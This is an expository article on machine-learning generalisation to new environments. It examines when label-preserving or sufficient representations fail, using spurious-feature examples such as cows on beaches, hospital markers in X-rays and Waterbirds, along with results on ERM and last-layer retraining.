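# Label-preserving representations and generalisation to new environments

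## Environments, representations and information about the label

Supervised machine learning fits a predictor to examples of inputs paired with labels, then applies it to new inputs. The standard theory assumes that the new inputs come from the same source as the training examples, but often they do not. For example, a model trained on scans from three hospitals may be used in a fourth, or a model trained on some families of molecules may be used to rank others. Many predictors first turn the input into features and then predict the label from those features. The features can fail in a new environment even if they keep all the input's information about the label, which seems a natural goal for the first stage. Researchers disagree about when this happens and what other properties the features should have.

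### The cow on the beach

The standard example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. The tagger labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with confidence 0.99. Its top five labels for a cow on a beach included water, beach and seashore but no animal.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned this into a thought experiment. A network is trained to tell cows from camels, but most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so it learns to label green backgrounds as cows and beige ones as camels. The 2018 paper by Beery and colleagues has no cow-versus-camel classifier, but later papers sometimes describe the thought experiment as one that Beery and colleagues ran. One example is *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck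 for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021).

Beery and colleagues used pictures from 20 fixed wildlife cameras in the American Southwest and trained a classifier for 15 kinds of animal on ten of the sites. It misclassified 19.06% of images taken at those sites on other days and 41.04% of images from nine new sites. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at new sites was still more than double. The overall mix of species was similar at old and new sites, so a change in that mix probably doesn't explain the difference.

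The problem persists in models developed since 2018. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes links between object and background (zebras with grassland, sharks with water) as a dominant source of such errors in models like CLIP, which learns by matching images to text. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in larger systems, which may rely on the background even when evidence for the object is missing or contradicts what the background suggests.

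### Environments, predictors and risk

An environment is a setting in which people collect data, such as a hospital or a camera site. Each environment e has its own joint distribution of input X and label Y, which gives the probability of every pairing of the two. A new environment is one that supplied no training data. *Enforcing Predictive Invariance across Structured Biomedical Domains* (Jin, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2020) treats each molecular scaffold (the core of a molecule without its side chains) and each protein family as an environment. These environments can be tiny. One toxicity task has about 1,600 scaffolds, and three quarters of them occur in only one molecule.

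For cows and camels, take two training environments with the proportions that Arjovsky and colleagues suggest. In the first country 80% of cows stand on grass, in the second 90%. To keep the arithmetic easy, let camels stand on sand at the same rates, and let half the photographs in each country show cows. Then shrink each photograph to two facts, the animal's shape and the background, and suppose that shape settles the label. Shape is a stable feature, one whose relation to the label is the same in all environments. Background is an unstable feature, because its relation to the label changes from one environment to the next. (Papers often write "invariant" and "spurious" for these.)

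A representation is a function phi that turns an input x into features phi(x). For a photograph, phi might return the shape, the background, both, or the same constant for every photograph. The head is the function that turns features into a prediction, and the predictor f applies phi and then the head.

A loss function scores a single prediction against the true label. The zero-one loss, for instance, charges 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The risk of f in environment e is its expected loss there:

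R^e(f) = E[ loss(f(X), Y) ], with X and Y drawn from environment e.

Under zero-one loss, the risk is the error rate. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" has risk 0.2 in the first country and 0.1 in the second. On a beach, where both cows and camels stand on sand, the rule classifies every animal as a camel. Its risk there is 0.5 if there are equal numbers of each. The shape rule has risk 0 in all three places.

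The goal that Arjovsky and colleagues set, and that much of the later literature adopts, is a low worst case. Write E_tr for the training environments and E_all for a larger set that contains them. The aim is to choose f to minimise

max over e in E_all of R^e(f).

E_all includes environments that nobody has sampled, and even hypothetical ones, such as Arjovsky and colleagues' example of a world with the Sun switched off. Taking the maximum over E_all is a harsh criterion, since a single bad environment determines the score. But it doesn't require the researcher to specify how probable each unseen environment is, which is usually unknown.

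### Empirical risk minimisation

The default way to train a predictor is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the predictor with the lowest average loss on the training data. *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, by Vapnik, gives the classic statement. Inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution P(x), and a "supervisor" labels each one according to P(y | x), a fixed conditional distribution over labels given the input. The true risk under these distributions is unknown, so the learner minimises the average loss on the sample instead. This works when, as the sample grows, the average loss on the sample converges to the true risk uniformly over the class of candidate functions.

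Both distributions are fixed, and the set-up has no index for the environment. When data come from several environments, ERM pools them and treats the pool as one source. The guarantee then covers future draws from that pool, in the same proportions. If the two countries contribute equally, it applies to data in which the background matches the animal 85% of the time. Arjovsky and colleagues object that pooling discards evidence. For example, the makers of the MNIST digit set shuffled the handwriting of different writers so that training and test data would look alike, which removed information about what stays the same from one writer to another.

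*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) builds a numerical version of the cow problem. In its three environments, the background matches the animal with probability 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99, and cows make up 30%, 50% and 70% of the examples. The animal features determine the label exactly but are a hundred times smaller in scale than the background features. When the backgrounds are shuffled across examples at test time, ERM errs on 40%, 47% and 40% of the examples. Given these probabilities, a rule that used only the background would err on about 43%, 50% and 42%, so ERM had learned little beyond the background. The same method trained on shuffled backgrounds makes no errors.

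The animal features give zero error on the pooled data, which the background cannot do, so the pooled optimum, meaning the predictor that ERM reaches with unlimited data and capacity, uses the animal. Ordinary training stopped short of this optimum because reading such faint features takes very large weights, which gradient descent is slow to find. The failure is therefore not entirely due to the ERM criterion, and arguments about ERM go wrong when they treat a trained network as if it were the ideal ERM solution.

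### Measuring information in bits

"Keeping everything the input says about the label" has an exact meaning in information theory. The entropy of Y measures uncertainty about the label:

H(Y) = − sum over y of p(y) log2 p(y).

When cows and camels are equally common, H(Y) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The conditional entropy H(Y | Z) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after learning Z. The mutual information I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z) is how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about Y on average.

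Take the second country and let Z be the background. Given grass, the animal is a cow with probability 0.9, and the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log2 0.9 − 0.1 log2 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. Sand gives the same figure by symmetry. The background therefore carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the label. The same sum for other cases gives:

| What phi keeps | Bits about the label, 80% match | Bits, 90% match | Bits, 50% match |
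|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a constant) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Background | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Shape | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shape and background | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A representation phi(X) is sufficient for Y when Y is independent of X given phi(X), meaning that the photograph adds no information about the label once the features are known. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) gives this definition and the equivalent condition I(Y; phi(X)) = I(Y; X). I(Y; phi(X)) can never exceed I(Y; X), because processing an input cannot create information about its label. In the table, shape is sufficient, and so is shape with background. Sufficiency doesn't limit what else phi keeps, so the unprocessed photograph is also sufficient. The label-preserving property of Jin and colleagues is similar but takes the environment into account, requiring p(y | phi(x)) =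 p(y | x, e) in every training environment.

Mutual information is defined for a particular joint distribution, which limits what we can learn from it about a new environment. Suppose that in a third country only 10% of cows stand on grass and only 10% of camels on sand. The background still carries 0.53 bits about the label, as in the second country, because swapping the two backgrounds does not change the mutual information. But a head that learned "grass means cow" in the second country is wrong on 90% of photographs in the third.

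### Two kinds of shift, and the reach of the training data

A joint distribution factors as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), so it can change in two ways. Under covariate shift, p(x) changes, so some inputs become more common and others rarer, but p(y | x), the label probabilities for each input, stays the same. Under the other kind of shift, often called concept shift, p(y | x) itself changes. For example, if volunteers at one archive mislabel a tenth of the camel photographs and staff at another mislabel none, the same photograph has different label probabilities in the two archives.

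The kind of shift depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the whole photograph, moving the herd to the beach is covariate shift, because shape still determines the label. If the input is only the background, the same move changes the conditional distribution of the label. The probability of a cow given sand is 0.2 in the first country, 0.1 in the second and 0.5 on the beach. A representation that drops the stable feature, here shape, can therefore make a harmless shift harmful.

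Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, note that under covariate shift, a predictor with minimal risk in the source environment also predicts optimally in the target for every input that occurs in both. It may fail on inputs that occur only in the target. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability. (For continuous inputs, a point belongs to the support if every neighbourhood of it has positive probability.) Support overlap is the condition that values in a new environment also occurred somewhere in training, though they may be far more common in the new environment.

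A fifth of the cows in one country and a tenth in the other stand on sand, so all four combinations of shape and background occur in training, and the beach adds no new ones. If the background matched the animal 100% of the time, every training cow would be on grass and every training camel on sand, and the shape rule and the background rule would both have zero training error. The rules would disagree only about cows on sand and camels on grass. The training data would contain neither, so more photographs of the same kind would not help choose between the rules.

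Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, state formally that a distribution determines p(y | x) only on its own support, and that any value elsewhere is consistent with it. When the old and new supports differ, the usual measure of concept shift, the average gap between the old and new conditionals, becomes arbitrary, and no amount of data is enough to estimate it. They instead compare each old input with nearby new ones. Saying that p(y | x) "stays the same" for a cow on sand that no training environment could have produced therefore assumes something about how labels arise.

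### Why the new environments need some restriction

Without any restriction on E_all, no method can give a useful worst-case guarantee. In Ahuja and colleagues' version of the argument, the labels are 0 and 1 and a method outputs a predictor f. An unrestricted E_all contains an environment in which the label of every x is 1 − f(x), so f is always wrong there and its risk is 1. This holds for every f, so every method has a worst-case risk of 1, and we cannot use worst-case risk to choose between them. Guessing at random would lower the worst-case risk to one half, but the guesses would be useless.

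Generalisation can fail even if we exclude implausible environments, such as an archive that labels every cow as a camel. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied an easier problem, in which the learner also sees unlabelled inputs from the new environment. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), their results show that under covariate shift the learner's error can still exceed one half with high probability, even if one rule in the learner's class is guaranteed to do well in both environments. The same is true if, instead, rules in the class are guaranteed to barely distinguish the two input distributions.

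Ruan and colleagues prove a similar result for representations. They compare a representation chosen using only the source environment with a constant representation, which discards the input. For every target outside the source's support on which the chosen representation does better, there are many on which it does strictly worse.

*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, when the input space is infinite, considering only a few simple rules does not guarantee generalisation. However small the class of rules (beyond trivial cases) and however large the training set, some division of the inputs into seen and unseen makes generalisation fail for some true rule. The cow case with a 100% match shows that two rules are enough to cause failure if all the inputs on which they differ are unseen. A guarantee therefore applies to a class of rules together with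 a way of dividing the inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly concludes that theory in this area is a way to state, test and use assumptions about the shift, rather than a search for an algorithm that works under every shift.

In the cow example, one such assumption is that shape determines the label in every environment in E_all, while backgrounds may vary in any way. The shape rule then has a worst-case risk of 0, and the background rule has a worst-case risk of 1, reached when all the cows stand on sand and all the camels on grass. The training data can provide evidence against this assumption if shape does not determine the label in one of the sampled countries, but they cannot establish that it holds in countries that were not sampled.

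## What a label-preserving representation is and how it can fail

Jin and colleagues call a representation phi label-preserving if

p(y | phi(x)) = p(y | x, e)

for every training environment e and every input x that can occur there. The right-hand side is the best forecast of the label for someone who sees the whole input and also knows which environment it came from. The left-hand side is the best forecast from the features alone, on the pooled training data. If the two agree, neither the raw input nor the name of the environment would improve the forecast.

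This sounds like everything one could want from phi, but Jin and colleagues immediately add that such a representation may not generalise to new environments, because the features can depend on e. (They also prove that ERM's best head on such features already satisfies the constraint of invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, which requires one head to be optimal in every training environment at once.)

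### The strict definition and a weaker one

A weaker reading of "all the label information" is sufficiency on the pooled training data, meaning that p(y | phi(x)) = p(y | x) with the environment averaged out. The whole input always meets this condition, as *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (2025) notes, but may not meet the strict one.

The two archives from the previous section show the difference. In one, a tenth of the camel photographs are mislabelled, so a camel photograph is labelled "camel" with probability 0.9. In the other, none are mislabelled, so the probability is 1. If the archives contribute equally to the pool and the same photograph could have come from either, the pooled probability is 0.95. Keeping the whole photograph satisfies the weaker reading, but it gives a forecast of 0.95, which is wrong in both archives. No other function of the photograph does better, because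 the photograph contains no information about which archive it came from.

Write I(A; B | C) for the average information that B adds about A for someone who already knows C. Since phi(X) is a function of X, the chain rule for mutual information gives

I(Y; X, E | phi(X)) = I(Y; X | phi(X)) + I(Y; E | X).

The strict definition holds when the left side is zero, and the weaker one holds when the first term on the right is zero. The last term depends only on the data, not on phi, so if it is positive, no choice of features can satisfy the strict definition.

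A label-preserving representation exists exactly when, for each x, p(y | x, e) is the same in every training environment e where x can occur. Suppose phi is label-preserving and x occurs in two environments. Then p(y | x, e) equals p(y | phi(x)) in both, so the two conditionals are equal. Conversely, if the conditionals agree across environments, the pooled p(y | x) is an average of equal numbers and therefore equals each of them, so the identity map is label-preserving.

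The cow and camel countries pass this test because shape determines the label. A little label noise is enough to make a dataset fail it. Colored MNIST is a benchmark that Arjovsky and colleagues built from red and green handwritten digits. The digit predicts the label 75% of the time, and the colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. By Bayes' rule, when digit and colour point to the same label, that label has probability 0.96 in the first environment and 0.92 in the second. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (Federici, Tomioka and Forré, 2021) gives I(Y; E | X) for this training set as 0.00854 nats, or about 0.012 bits. This value is tiny but not zero, so Colored MNIST, one of the field's standard benchmarks, has no label-preserving representation in the strict sense.

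Slavutsky and Blei (2026) give a medical example in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*. If hospitals use different criteria to diagnose pneumonia, then in general no representation of the X-ray makes the diagnosis independent of the hospital, unless the X-ray reveals which hospital it came from. When the environment E can be determined from the input X, E gives no further information about Y, so I(Y; E | X) is zero and the two definitions coincide. Jin and colleagues work in this setting, because a molecule's scaffold can be computed from the molecule. The two archives would also fit this setting if each photograph had a watermark identifying its archive. The features would then include the watermark, and the head would predict 0.9 for one watermark and 1 for the other. These predictions would be correct in both archives, but they would depend on the environment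 in the way Jin and colleagues warn about.

### Lost information and misused information

A predictor can fail in a new environment because phi discarded something or because the head uses the features badly. Federici and colleagues separate the two. For a deterministic phi and a head q, the error in the new environment is

I_new(Y; X | phi(X)) + D( p_new(y | phi(x)) || q(y | phi(x)) ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average number of extra bits of log loss that q incurs compared with the best head for the new environment. The first term is lost information, which no head can recover. The second is misuse, and refitting the head on enough labelled data from the new environment would remove it.

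We can't tell from the predictions alone which of these has happened. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) shows that appending any extra function of x to phi leaves every prediction unchanged if the head doesn't use it, even though phi now contains more. So a network that classifies cows by their background may have discarded shape, or it may still carry shape in features that its head doesn't use. To find out, one can train a new head on the frozen features.

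Like sufficiency, label preservation sets no upper limit on what phi keeps, so the added function may even identify the environment.

### Keeping the wrong copy

In the earlier case, the background matches the animal in every training photograph, so shape and background each carry the full bit about the label. A phi that keeps only the background satisfies both the strict and the weaker definition, because in training the background determines the label with certainty, as do the whole photograph and the environment together. In a new environment where the background matches the label 10% of the time, the head trained on this phi scores 10%, while a shape rule would score 100%.

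Part of the failure is lost information. When the background matches the label in only 10% of photographs, as in the previous section's third country, it still carries 0.53 bits about the label, so a refitted head could reverse the rule and reach 90% accuracy. The remaining 0.47 bits were lost when phi discarded the shape. If the background matched half the time, the whole bit would be lost and no head could beat 50%. At least in the 10% case, misuse adds more to the log loss than lost information does, because a head that is 99% sure of its background rule incurs about 5.5 extra bits per photograph. If phi had kept both the shape and the background but the head relied on the background, the failure would be entirely misuse.

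Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) explain in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* why training may drop the second copy. Features lower cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, by supplying information about the label. Once one copy has supplied all of that information, keeping a second does not lower the loss further.

They tested this by adding a second feature to MNIST digits that also identifies the class. In one version, the feature is the position of a single pixel at the edge of the image. A standard network misclassified none of the training images but 73.80% of test images without the pixel. In another version, the background texture identifies the class during training, but the test images pair textures with digits at random. The error rate rose from zero in training to 87.83% in testing, close to the 90% expected from random guessing.

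Networks seem to learn whichever copy is easier to use, whether or not it will remain reliable in other environments. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reproduces the single-pixel result and then reduces the variation among the training digits. As the digits become more alike, the network uses them more and eventually ignores the pixel.

Other training objectives can have the same problem. Maximal coding rate reduction, for example, spreads the classes apart in feature space while compressing each one. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026) notes that this objective doesn't specify whether the object or the background should separate the classes. Its tests on bird photographs with the usual land and water backgrounds reversed suggest that the encoder relied on background. Requiring the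 smallest sufficient representation, which Achille and Soatto call minimal, doesn't help either, because in the cow example shape alone and background alone are both minimal, at one bit each.

Medical images offer a more realistic case. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) froze six pathology foundation models (networks pretrained on large collections of tissue images) and trained classifiers on their features. Each of the four datasets had two classes and two medical centres. The association between class and centre ranged from none to perfect in the training sets, and there was none in the test sets. Accuracy fell consistently as the association in training grew, although two of the models lost little accuracy on one breast cancer dataset. Because the models were frozen, each model's features were the same throughout, so the fall must have come from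 misuse of those features by the parts trained on top.

Adding more environments doesn't repair this kind of failure if the background matches the label perfectly in all of them. The background then looks as stable as the shape, as Federici and colleagues show for cows and camels. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the same point about shortcuts in general. A few exceptions do help, at least in principle. If the background matches 99% of the time, it carries only 0.92 bits about the label, so a phi that keeps nothing else is no longer label-preserving. Without exceptions, someone has to know from outside the data that shape is the stable feature.

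Training can also target the loss of information directly. Jacobsen and colleagues used an invertible network, which cannot discard information, and penalised any label information left in the features that the classifier does not use. With the same architecture, this reduced the error from 57.09% to 34.73% in the single-pixel test and from 73.71% to 59.99% in the texture test. The remaining errors are still large. Even when every copy of the label information is in the features that the classifier uses, the classifier can still rely on the wrong copy.

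Even when the environment labels are known, using them to correct the features can make results worse. Carretero and colleagues tried ComBat, a standard correction that removes differences between centres in the features' mean and variance. It lowered their combined score for accuracy and robustness in 34 of 48 configurations and raised it in the other 14.

### A rule that depends on the environment

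Suppose a feature u is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In environment 1 the label equals u, and in environment 2 the label equals 1 − u. Each image also carries a visible marker m, perhaps a stamp from the scanner, that identifies the environment.

| Marker m | Feature u | Label in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

If the environments contribute equally, neither u nor m alone carries any information about the label, but together they carry the full bit. The representation (u, m) is label-preserving under both definitions, which coincide here because the marker m identifies the environment.

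In environment 3, the scanner prints stamp 1 and u has no relation to the label. The trained head applies the rule from environment 1 and scores 50%, with full confidence in every answer. If the label were the opposite of u there, the head would score 0%. Support overlap does not prevent this failure, since every pair of values in environment 3 also occurred in training. This is concept shift, because p(y | x) changed.

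If u and m make up the whole input, phi has lost nothing. The input could also include a stable feature s that matches the label 75% of the time in every environment. In training, s adds nothing once u and m are given, so the pooled optimum doesn't use it even if phi keeps it. The head then scores 50% in environment 3, though it could score 75% by using s. A phi that drops s is also label-preserving in training, but in environment 3 it loses the 0.19 bits of information that s carries about the label.

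Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found something close to this in chest X-rays. A network could identify the hospital for 99.95% of X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai Hospital. Pneumonia labels were on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones. The two hospitals differed in both their patients and their labelling rules. Software labelled a Mount Sinai X-ray positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility, a more liberal rule than those used elsewhere. The same image could therefore have had different labels at the two hospitals.

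Models were scored by AUC, the probability that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A model trained on X-rays from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the two combined, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone, 0.733 on those from the NIH alone and 0.815 on those from a third hospital network, in Indiana. Much of the 0.931 probably came from recognising the hospital.

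These figures don't show that pooling made the model worse in Indiana. Networks trained on a single hospital scored 0.725 and 0.756 there, and all the estimates are rough because Indiana had only 39 positive cases. A controlled experiment by Zech and colleagues gives better evidence of harm. They drew equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals and varied the pneumonia rate at each while keeping the overall rate at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on the two combined and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. The confidence intervals for the two Indiana scores overlap, but the pattern is what the marker example predicts.

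Markers of this kind are common in medical features. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) finds that all ten models it evaluates strongly encode the medical centre. Their features predict the centre more accurately than they predict the tissue source or the cancer type.

Fixing this failure requires knowing something about how the rule varies. In the toy example, if the rule in environment 3 is one of the two seen in training, one labelled example from that environment is enough to identify it. Equalising the disease rates, as in the controlled experiment, removes the marker's usefulness if only the rates differ, but not if the labelling criteria also differ.

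Slavutsky and Blei assume that environments are drawn from a common population. Averaging the forecasts of the training hospitals can at best recover p(y | x) for those hospitals, so Slavutsky and Blei model each hospital's effect as a random shift, estimate how much the shifts vary, and average over the whole distribution of shifts. This seems reasonable when there are many hospitals and their effects are shifts, but neither condition holds for a rule that reverses between two environments.

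### Feature values absent from training

The remaining failure can occur when phi keeps everything and the rule never changes. Jin and colleagues sketch a case in which the environments differ by a translation of one coordinate, x1, while the label depends only on whether the other, x2, is positive. To put numbers on it, let x2 be −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let x1 be 0 in environment 1, 1 in environment 2 and 10 in the new environment. Compare two rules for predicting a positive label:

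- x2 > 0
- x2 + 0.5 x1 > 0

Both make no errors in training. In the new environment the second rule computes 4 or 6, calls every example positive and scores 50%.

The identity map is label-preserving here under both definitions, and it loses no information. The error comes from the head, but the training data gave no basis for choosing a better one. Training data don't determine p(y | x) outside their support, so any guarantee there has to come from the learner's inductive bias, as Federici and colleagues note. An algorithm that looks for the widest gap between the classes would choose the correct rule in this example, but that result depends on the algorithm and the arrangement of the points, not on label preservation.

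The toxicity task from the previous section is an extreme case. Most scaffolds occur in only one molecule, and for those molecules the scaffold's name is enough to look up the label in the training sample. A phi that kept only the scaffold's name would preserve the label on that part of the sample, but it would map every molecule with a new scaffold to a value that the head was not trained on.

One fix is to choose features whose values recur in new environments. If phi keeps only x2, the new environment produces −1 and 1, and the head was trained on both. Ruan and colleagues prove a general version of this result, assuming that the best predictor is the same in every environment and that the set of best predictions is the same in each. Under these assumptions, a representation is optimal for transfer from one environment to another exactly when it minimises the risk across all environments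 and takes the same set of values in each. Checking this requires some knowledge of the new environments. Ruan and colleagues suggest that text descriptions of images can provide this knowledge, because a sketch and a photograph of the same object often have similar captions.

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, collect several such conditions. They assume that the label depends on a stable factor in the same way everywhere, and that the training environments together cover all the values of that factor. Being optimal in every training environment is then necessary for success elsewhere but not sufficient. Any one of three additions makes it sufficient:

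- phi responds only to the stable factor
- the training environments cover every combination of stable and unstable values
- the predictor stays optimal under all transformations that leave the stable factor alone

These would also fix the wrong-copy failure, but they don't cover the marker example, where the relation the head learned holds only in the training environments.

### Label information relative to a set of distributions

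Whether a representation preserves labels depends on which distributions we consider, and so far we have considered only the training environments. Including the new environment has a different effect in each example.

In the cows and camels example, the background alone no longer qualifies as a label-preserving representation, because it no longer determines the label while the whole photograph still does. Shape alone still qualifies. In the marker example, the same input now has different label probabilities in environments 1 and 3, so the existence condition fails and no representation qualifies, including the whole input.

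In the translation example, the identity map preserves the label across any set of environments that share the rule, but a head trained on it at x1 = 0 and x1 = 1 could still fail at x1 = 10. So a representation that preserves the label in every environment of interest doesn't guarantee a good predictor, because the head is fitted only to the training environments.

The claim that a representation preserves all the label information is incomplete unless it specifies which distributions it covers. If it covers only the training environments, we can test it with the available data. If it includes new environments, it also depends on an assumption about how they relate to the training environments.

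## The case for keeping all label information and pooling the data

The case for empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is that designing features to discard whatever looks unstable is usually a mistake, even though label preservation guarantees little outside the training environments. Discarding information has a definite downside, and when a network trained with ERM fails in a new environment, its features are often good enough and the error comes from the head.

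### The cost of discarding information

Take any representation phi and any head c. The predictor c(phi(x)) is itself a function of x, so a learner with access to the whole input could have chosen it too. The lowest risk achievable from phi therefore can't be below the lowest risk achievable from x, whatever the loss function. Under log loss, the gap has an exact size:

H(Y | phi(X)) − H(Y | X) = I(Y; X | phi(X)).

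For a phi that keeps only the background, with a 90% match, this gap is the 0.47 bits per photograph found earlier.

The loss is also permanent. The data-processing inequality gives I(Y; g(phi(X))) ≤ I(Y; phi(X)) for any later stage g, so no extra layer or better head can restore the label information that phi discarded.

Both inequalities hold in every environment, including new ones, where even an unstable feature may be useful. Suppose fog in a new park hides the animal's shape in half of the photographs, and the background matches the animal 90% of the time. The best head that uses shape alone leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty per photograph, while the best head that also uses the background leaves 0.23.

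However, these results compare the best heads for a given environment. A head fitted in other environments may do worse with more features, as in the scanner-stamp example. The results therefore show that a richer representation makes good predictions possible in the new environment, but not that training will produce them.

*Human Heterogeneity Invariant Stress Sensing* (2025), a study of detecting stress from wearable sensors, provides some practical evidence that discarding information can harm generalisation. The researchers trained an ERM model on a control group, using only the 257 features they found did not differ significantly between groups of people. The model generalised poorly to people with opioid use disorder. The paper suggests that the selection had removed features that varied between groups but were informative. That explanation is plausible, though the experiment doesn't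 rule out others.

If phi is label-preserving, the best forecast in each training environment is the same function of phi(x), so we can fit one head to the pooled data without compromising between environments. Pooling also gives the head far more examples. In the toxicity task, fitting a separate head to each scaffold is unrealistic because most scaffolds occur in only one molecule.

### Good features under a bad head

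Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, tested whether features or heads were the bottleneck. They used image datasets from DomainBed, a benchmark suite in which each dataset contains several environments, such as photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object. They compared three procedures:

- train the whole network on the training environments only, as usual
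- train the features in the same way, freeze them, and then fit a new linear head using labelled examples from all environments, including the test environment
- train the whole network on all environments, including the test environment

Rosenfeld and colleagues call the second and third procedures "cheating" because a real user has no labels from the new environment, though the heads were not trained on the images used for testing. The second procedure improved on the state of the art by about 10–15% and usually came close to the third, although it fell about 5% short in a few environments. If ERM had learned the wrong features, the second procedure should have done much worse than the third.

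Rosenfeld and colleagues checked whether any sufficiently large set of features would let a linear head do this well. They fitted cheating heads to the features of the pretrained network, before any training on the DomainBed data. These heads did not reliably perform well, so ERM training on the other environments had made the features more useful in the new one.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson reached a similar conclusion for shortcuts within a single dataset. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), they trained networks on Waterbirds, a dataset of landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, varying how often the bird matched the background. They then tested the networks on ordinary images and on birds against plain grey. Each score is the accuracy on the worst group, which is the combination of bird and background with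 the lowest accuracy or, on grey, the type of bird with the lowest accuracy.

| Match between bird and background in training | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network trained on perfectly matched images did badly when the background was misleading, but it could recognise the birds almost as well as the other networks when the background was removed. Some of this ability may come from pretraining, since all the networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

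This suggested a cheap remedy. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network with ERM, discarded its last layer and fitted a new one by logistic regression on a small dataset containing equal numbers from every group. They tried it on two image datasets and two text datasets:

| Dataset and label | Unstable feature | Worst group: ERM | Worst group: new head | Average: ERM | Average: new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
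| Waterbirds, type of bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA, blond hair | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI, relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments, toxicity | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The features were identical before and after, so the improvement in the worst group came entirely from the head. Average accuracy fell because the average weights groups by how common they are in training, where the unstable feature helps.

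### Information present and information used

These experiments rely on the difference between what features contain and what the head uses. Sevetlidis's fiber criterion formalises this difference. A fiber is the set of all pairs of representation and head that produce the same predictor. Sevetlidis proves that the predictor determines a property of the representation exactly when that property is the same for every pair in the fiber.

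We cannot determine from accuracy whether a representation is invariant, even if accuracy is perfect in every environment in E_all. Suppose phi1 returns the animal's shape, and its head answers "cow" for cow shapes. Suppose phi2 returns both the shape and the background, but its head applies the same rule to the shape and ignores the background. The two predictors give the same answer on every possible photograph, so they have the same accuracy in every environment. But moving a cow from grass to sand changes phi2(x) and not phi1(x), so only phi1 is invariant to the background.

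An exception is an injective head, which never maps two different feature values to the same output. With such a head, any change in the features changes the predictions, so the representation is invariant to a change of background exactly when the predictor is. But a linear head that turns two thousand features into two class scores cannot be injective on its whole feature space. In general, a claim that the representation is invariant needs further support, such as a restricted architecture or a direct measurement of the features.

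The criterion supports the case for ERM in one respect. Features can reveal the hospital or the background without the predictor depending on either. Changing the background and seeing whether the prediction changes is a better test than checking what the features reveal, because it tests the predictor itself.

But it also shows a risk in keeping everything. If somebody later refits the head on photographs in which every cow stands on grass, a head on phi2 might learn the background rule, while no head on phi1 could. The drop in accuracy that Carretero and colleagues found with frozen pathology models is an example of this risk. Keeping the background is harmless only if whoever fits the head has suitable data.

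### Does training find the stable feature?

A more serious objection is that gradient training may produce a network that relies on an unstable feature even when a stable one gives a lower loss. The pooled optimum would then poorly describe the trained network. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) uses two terms from earlier work. A feature's predictivity is the fraction of examples in which it indicates the correct label, and its availability is how easily the model can extract and use it. ERM's criterion favours predictive features, but availability also influences which features the network learns.

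Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed how strong this effect can be. They joined an easy image to a hard one, pairing a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car in every example of one class, and a handwritten 1 with a truck in the other. Four standard architectures reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Shuffling the vehicles across examples did not change the predictions, although a network trained on the vehicles alone classified 95.4% of them correctly.

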